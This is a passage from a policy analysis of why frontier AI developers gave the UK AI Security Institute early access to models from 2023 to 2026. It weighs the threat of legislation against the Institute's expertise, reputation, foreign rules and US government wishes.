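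Narayan came closer than Kyle to a conventional threat. Sandle's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation* quotes him as saying on 3 August 2026 that if regulation came to seem a better way to protect the public, "of course, we will look at it". This again tied the prospect of a law to companies' conduct, but he did not say what failure would lead to a bill or how soon.

The voluntary system failed visibly within a month, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Breese reported that Narayan responded at the Labour conference by saying he would not do a bill for the sake of it. The government tabled its clause on AI incidents in the cyber bill only after the White House had relented. These events would have given developers little reason to think that refusing access would quickly lead to a law.

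### Five explanations and what each predicts

If fear of a British law was not the main motive, four others are plausible. A developer could act on several at once, but each would lead it to expand or reduce access in different circumstances.

| Explanation | Access should grow when | Access should shrink when |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a British law | A tough bill looks likely and companies can avoid it | The bill recedes |
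| The Institute's expertise | Models become more dangerous and the testers more skilled | Other testers can do the same work |
| Reputation and public commitments | Critics expose a company that has withheld a model | Few people are watching |
| Duties elsewhere | Foreign laws reward or require outside testing | Those laws weaken, or other testers satisfy them |
| The wishes of the US government | Washington supports British testing | Washington objects |

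Some of this expertise is hard for developers to hire. When a model answers a question about a pathogen, an engineer may be alarmed by details that are useless to an attacker, or may overlook the one step that an attacker is missing. People with access to classified weapons work can judge such answers better, and can warn a developer without revealing everything they know.

The main foreign duties come from the EU and California. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, developers of the riskiest models should use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A Californian law passed in September 2025 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's risks. Neither the code nor the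 law requires developers to use the British Institute, so they can better explain a general interest in outside testing than a preference for British testers.

### The bill's prospects and the record of access

Two company accounts from September 2025 fill gaps in the record of early access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested one of Anthropic's defence systems on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the Institute's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, including those for GPT-5. These tests began in May 2025 and continued through GPT-5's release in August. Neither account establishes that the Institute measured the full abilities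 of these models before release.

The table below compares this access with the prospects of a British law on frontier models. The ratings in the second column are judgements based on what politicians were saying at the time.

| Period | Prospect of a law | Documented access |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2023 | Low: ministers expect to legislate "eventually" | Companies offer early access, but ministers name no models |
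| January–June 2024 | Rising: Labour leads the polls and promises binding rules | Claude 3 withheld; Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested before release |
| July–December 2024 | Highest: the King's Speech and Kyle's promises | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tested before release |
| January–June 2025 | Falling: ministers stop giving dates | Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives late; Anthropic and OpenAI give deep access to safeguards |
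| July–December 2025 | Low: Kendall expects no overarching bill | Tests of safeguards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1; Google promises "priority" access |
| January–June 2026 | Very low: no AI bill in the King's Speech | Mythos and Fable tested before release, according to a minister |
| July–November 2026 | Low, with a possible route through the cyber bill | GPT-6 Astra tested; Mythos 5.1 withheld; access restored in October |

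During 2024 a law became more likely and developers gave the Institute more access, as one would expect if the threat of a law kept them cooperating. The turning point seems to have come in June, when Anthropic let the Institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Institute, according to Dataconomy (2024). But by then Politico had embarrassed the companies that withheld models, the Seoul summit had drawn attention to their promises, and the Institute had become more capable. OpenAI had also lost prominent staff and faced criticism for closing a team that worked on controlling very advanced AI. Fear of Labour's law may have contributed, but the timing doesn't distinguish its effect from the effects of these other causes.

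From early 2025 to mid-2026, the bill became less likely while the Institute's documented access to models deepened. This counts against the simplest version of the threat explanation, which predicts that companies would have withdrawn as a law became less likely. Some of the apparent growth could be due to better publicity, since companies described access in 2025 that they might not have mentioned a year earlier. But Anthropic wrote that its work with the two governments began with consultations and grew into continuing access at several stages of a model's development, which suggests a real increase.

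The growth in access doesn't refute the threat explanation, because other conditions changed too:

- A British law remained possible, and in July 2025 ministers were still promising to consult on one.
- European and American laws drew nearer, so a developer might have wanted experience of outside testing even if it had stopped worrying about Britain.
- Models became more dangerous, which gave developers more to learn from a test and more to lose from a mistake.
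- Developers had already paid much of the cost of starting. Once lawyers had settled an agreement and engineers had built secure access, continuing was cheaper than starting had been.

That last point means the bill could have had a lasting effect. A developer could have agreed to testing in 2024 because it expected a law, then continued after a law looked less likely because the arrangement had proved useful.

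Comparing developers at the same date removes some of these complications, because they all faced the same prospective bill. In spring 2025, Google was late in giving the Institute Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had more to lose in Britain than most of its rivals. Anthropic was letting British testers examine its safeguards before release at the time. In September 2026, OpenAI submitted Astra, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The chances of a British law cannot explain these differences unless the companies judged those chances very differently.

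In the United States, every major frontier developer had also voluntarily agreed by May 2026 to give CAISI unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies will evidently accept government testing without a law that requires it. But they may find Washington harder to refuse than London, so these agreements do not show that they would accept testing without any pressure.

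The clearest change came in September 2026, when the US government asked developers to wait before giving the Institute early access. Access resumed after the government withdrew the request. A British law was no less likely than it had been that summer, and the Institute was no less skilled. This is strong evidence that US objections can stop British testing, but weaker evidence about why developers wanted that testing before anyone objected. It is also only one episode, and Anthropic had its own agreement with the US government and a planned share sale to consider.

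Washington's attitude also fits developers' cooperation in the earlier years. NIST, which houses the American testers, planned in 2024 to work closely with the Institute when it gave Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on their models. In a 2025 statement, it welcomed joint work by the two governments' testers. Then, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, Trump's executive order of June 2026 put the American preview ahead of access for any other "trusted partner". The September request followed the same order of priority.

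### Evidence of motive

OpenAI and Anthropic both explained in September 2025 why they worked with government testers, and neither mentioned a law. OpenAI wrote that the collaboration gave it access to national security expertise, helped it find problems it might otherwise miss, and built trust in its products. Anthropic cited governments' knowledge of cyber security, intelligence analysis and how attackers might use AI.

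These statements are weak evidence on their own. A company that cooperated because it feared regulation would have no reason to say so, and would gain more by calling its testers valuable partners. The two companies published their accounts on the same day, and the AI Security Institute welcomed both in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. This was joint publicity, so the three accounts do not independently confirm one another.

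The companies' responses to the test results are better evidence. OpenAI says the Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, it changed its products, how it enforces its rules and how it trains the systems that detect misuse. Anthropic says one attack that government testers found led it to redesign its safeguards instead of only fixing that fault. A company that wanted only to please ministers could have allowed the tests and done much less afterwards.

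Reporting from inside the Institute supports the same conclusion. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that testers had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who led the team, said that companies tried to fix the problems and reported back. Davies had an interest in presenting his work as useful, but the speed of the attack suggests that OpenAI's own testing had missed some weaknesses.

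The Institute's staff were also part of its appeal to developers. Some came from the intelligence agencies, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director that May, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Others had worked for the companies whose models they were now testing. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team, according to the AI Security Institute. Developers may have trusted particular people as well as valued their skills, but the available evidence does not distinguish between these motives.

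According to The New York Times, however, the Institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create their leading models. A company might withhold this information because testers don't need it to help with safeguards, or because it wants to satisfy the government while doing as little as possible.

The Institute's value to developers could also decline if other organisations learn to do similar work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed to growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profit organisations. A developer that could get equally good tests from CAISI would have less to lose by excluding the Institute.

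The first offers of access are hard to attribute to a British bill, since Sunak's government had no plan for one. He met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street in 2023. He later recalled that they told him AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, with serious implications for national security. That October, Anthropic answered the government's questions about nine areas of safety, including outside testing and the security of model weights, in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*.

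The companies might still have expected some kind of regulation. Halfteck's classification includes "anticipatory" threats, which presumably cover companies that act before lawmakers threaten them. That may describe what happened in 2023. But if any law a company might imagine counts as a threat, the explanation fits almost any cooperation, and no timeline could test it.

The evidence that developers cooperated to protect their reputations is mostly about timing. Dataconomy presented OpenAI's agreement with the American testers, which followed its British one, as an apparent response to criticism of the company's safety record. Anthropic gave the Institute a model about two months after Politico reported that it had withheld one, and Google promised priority access after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic and Google may already have been planning to improve access, but public criticism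 would help explain the timing.

Public commitments probably make it harder for a developer to stop outside testing altogether. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments lists the Institute as one of several outside testers, along with CAISI and the non-profit METR, so Anthropic could drop the Institute and still say it used outside evaluators. Anthropic's reputation did not prevent it from withholding Mythos 5.1.

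OpenAI has been quite open about putting the US government first. In a document on its international partnerships, it wrote that working closely with the US government was the best way to advance what it calls democratic AI. In another statement, it argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, partly so that companies do not face different rules in different states. These views help explain why an American request carried so much weight, but OpenAI could hold them and still want British tests when Washington has no objection.

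Neither Kyle, in his public reassurances, nor Narayan, in a vague warning, named a consequence for any particular refusal. Officials and companies negotiated access in private, so someone may have raised the bill in those talks without leaving a public record. A private warning that linked the bill to a refusal would be the best evidence that the threat of a law kept developers cooperating.

### Whether cooperation delayed the law

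Companies' cooperation could also have weakened the case for a bill. Ministers did cite that cooperation in their arguments. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that testing models in close collaboration with developers was "the best way to proceed", according to Parallel Parliament.

Narayan made the argument most fully on 8 July 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He told MPs that Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He said he knew of no other country outside the United States that had obtained such access by law. Britain had succeeded through "state capacity" rather than regulation, he said, and he asked why it should switch to another method. He did not rule out a statutory footing later.

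His comparison shows that expertise can secure access without a law, but not that a law would fail. If other countries have not tried to compel early access, their lack of success is not evidence of whether compulsion works. Ministers could also use both methods. A legal duty would be of little use without skilled testers, but they could rely on it when a company refused access.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, challenged the quality of the access at the same hearing. He said the Institute had been unable to verify that GPT-5.5's final configuration was effective, and had produced only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had too little time. Narayan disputed this and offered to send the committee more detail, but he also described Britain's ability to obtain models as "very tenuous". Two months later, the Institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

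If successful cooperation had been the main obstacle to a law, the loss of access should have revived the frontier bill. It had not done so in September 2026, although ministers tabled the clause in the cyber bill the following month. The attacks by AI agents that summer explain the clause at least as well as the loss of access does. Ministers had also left the frontier bill out of the King's Speech in July 2024, when the record of access was still poor, which counts against the idea that cooperation was the main obstacle.

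Cooperation therefore probably made the delay easier to defend without being its main cause. The other causes, such as the copyright dispute, would have remained even if the Institute had tested fewer models.

Even a small effect of this kind makes the timeline harder to interpret. If companies cooperated to avoid a law, and ministers dropped the law because companies cooperated, the bill would become less likely while access remained good, just as it might if the threat had no effect. September 2026 is the best test of such a bargain, because the government's part was to legislate if access failed. Ministers chose diplomacy instead. They may have thought that a bill would make it harder to persuade Washington, but that would also give companies reason to doubt that the government would legislate.

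Halfteck criticises legislative threats because they let politicians change companies' behaviour without a vote or review by the courts. He prefers legislation with deferred implementation and a contingent sunset clause, which seems to mean a law that Parliament passes now, brings into force later, and lets lapse if firms have achieved its aims. Parliament could apply this to the Institute by enacting a testing duty that took effect only if access fell below a published standard. Developers could then see what would trigger the duty, and ministers could not keep promising a bill without passing one. The government would also have to publish enough about access for outsiders to judge whether companies had met the standard.

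### How the explanations rank

The best explanation for why developers kept giving the Institute access is that they valued its expertise. This fits the companies' first offers in 2023, the deeper access in 2025, and their work to fix the weaknesses that testers found. The evidence supports only moderate confidence, because much of it comes from the companies and the Institute, which all benefit from describing the arrangement as a success.

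The wishes of the US government are the second most important reason for cooperation, but they take precedence over other motives when they conflict. There is strong evidence that Washington can interrupt British access, despite the uncertainty about Mythos 5.1, but less evidence that American encouragement first led companies to work with the Institute.

Reputation ranks third. It plausibly explains why Anthropic and Google improved access after public criticism, but the only evidence in both cases is timing, and a company can protect its reputation by using other testers. Duties outside the UK rank fourth, because the deeper access of spring 2025 began before the European code was finished, and neither that code nor the Californian law favours British testers. These duties may matter more as regulators begin to enforce them.

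We rank fear of a British law last among the reasons developers have cooperated since early 2025, and we have fairly high confidence that it was not the main one. Our ranking for 2024 is much less certain. A Labour law then looked likely, and companies may have agreed to testing partly to prepare for it or influence it. Internal company records from spring 2024, or an honest account from someone who negotiated the first access agreements, could lead us to rank the threat of a law much higher for that year.
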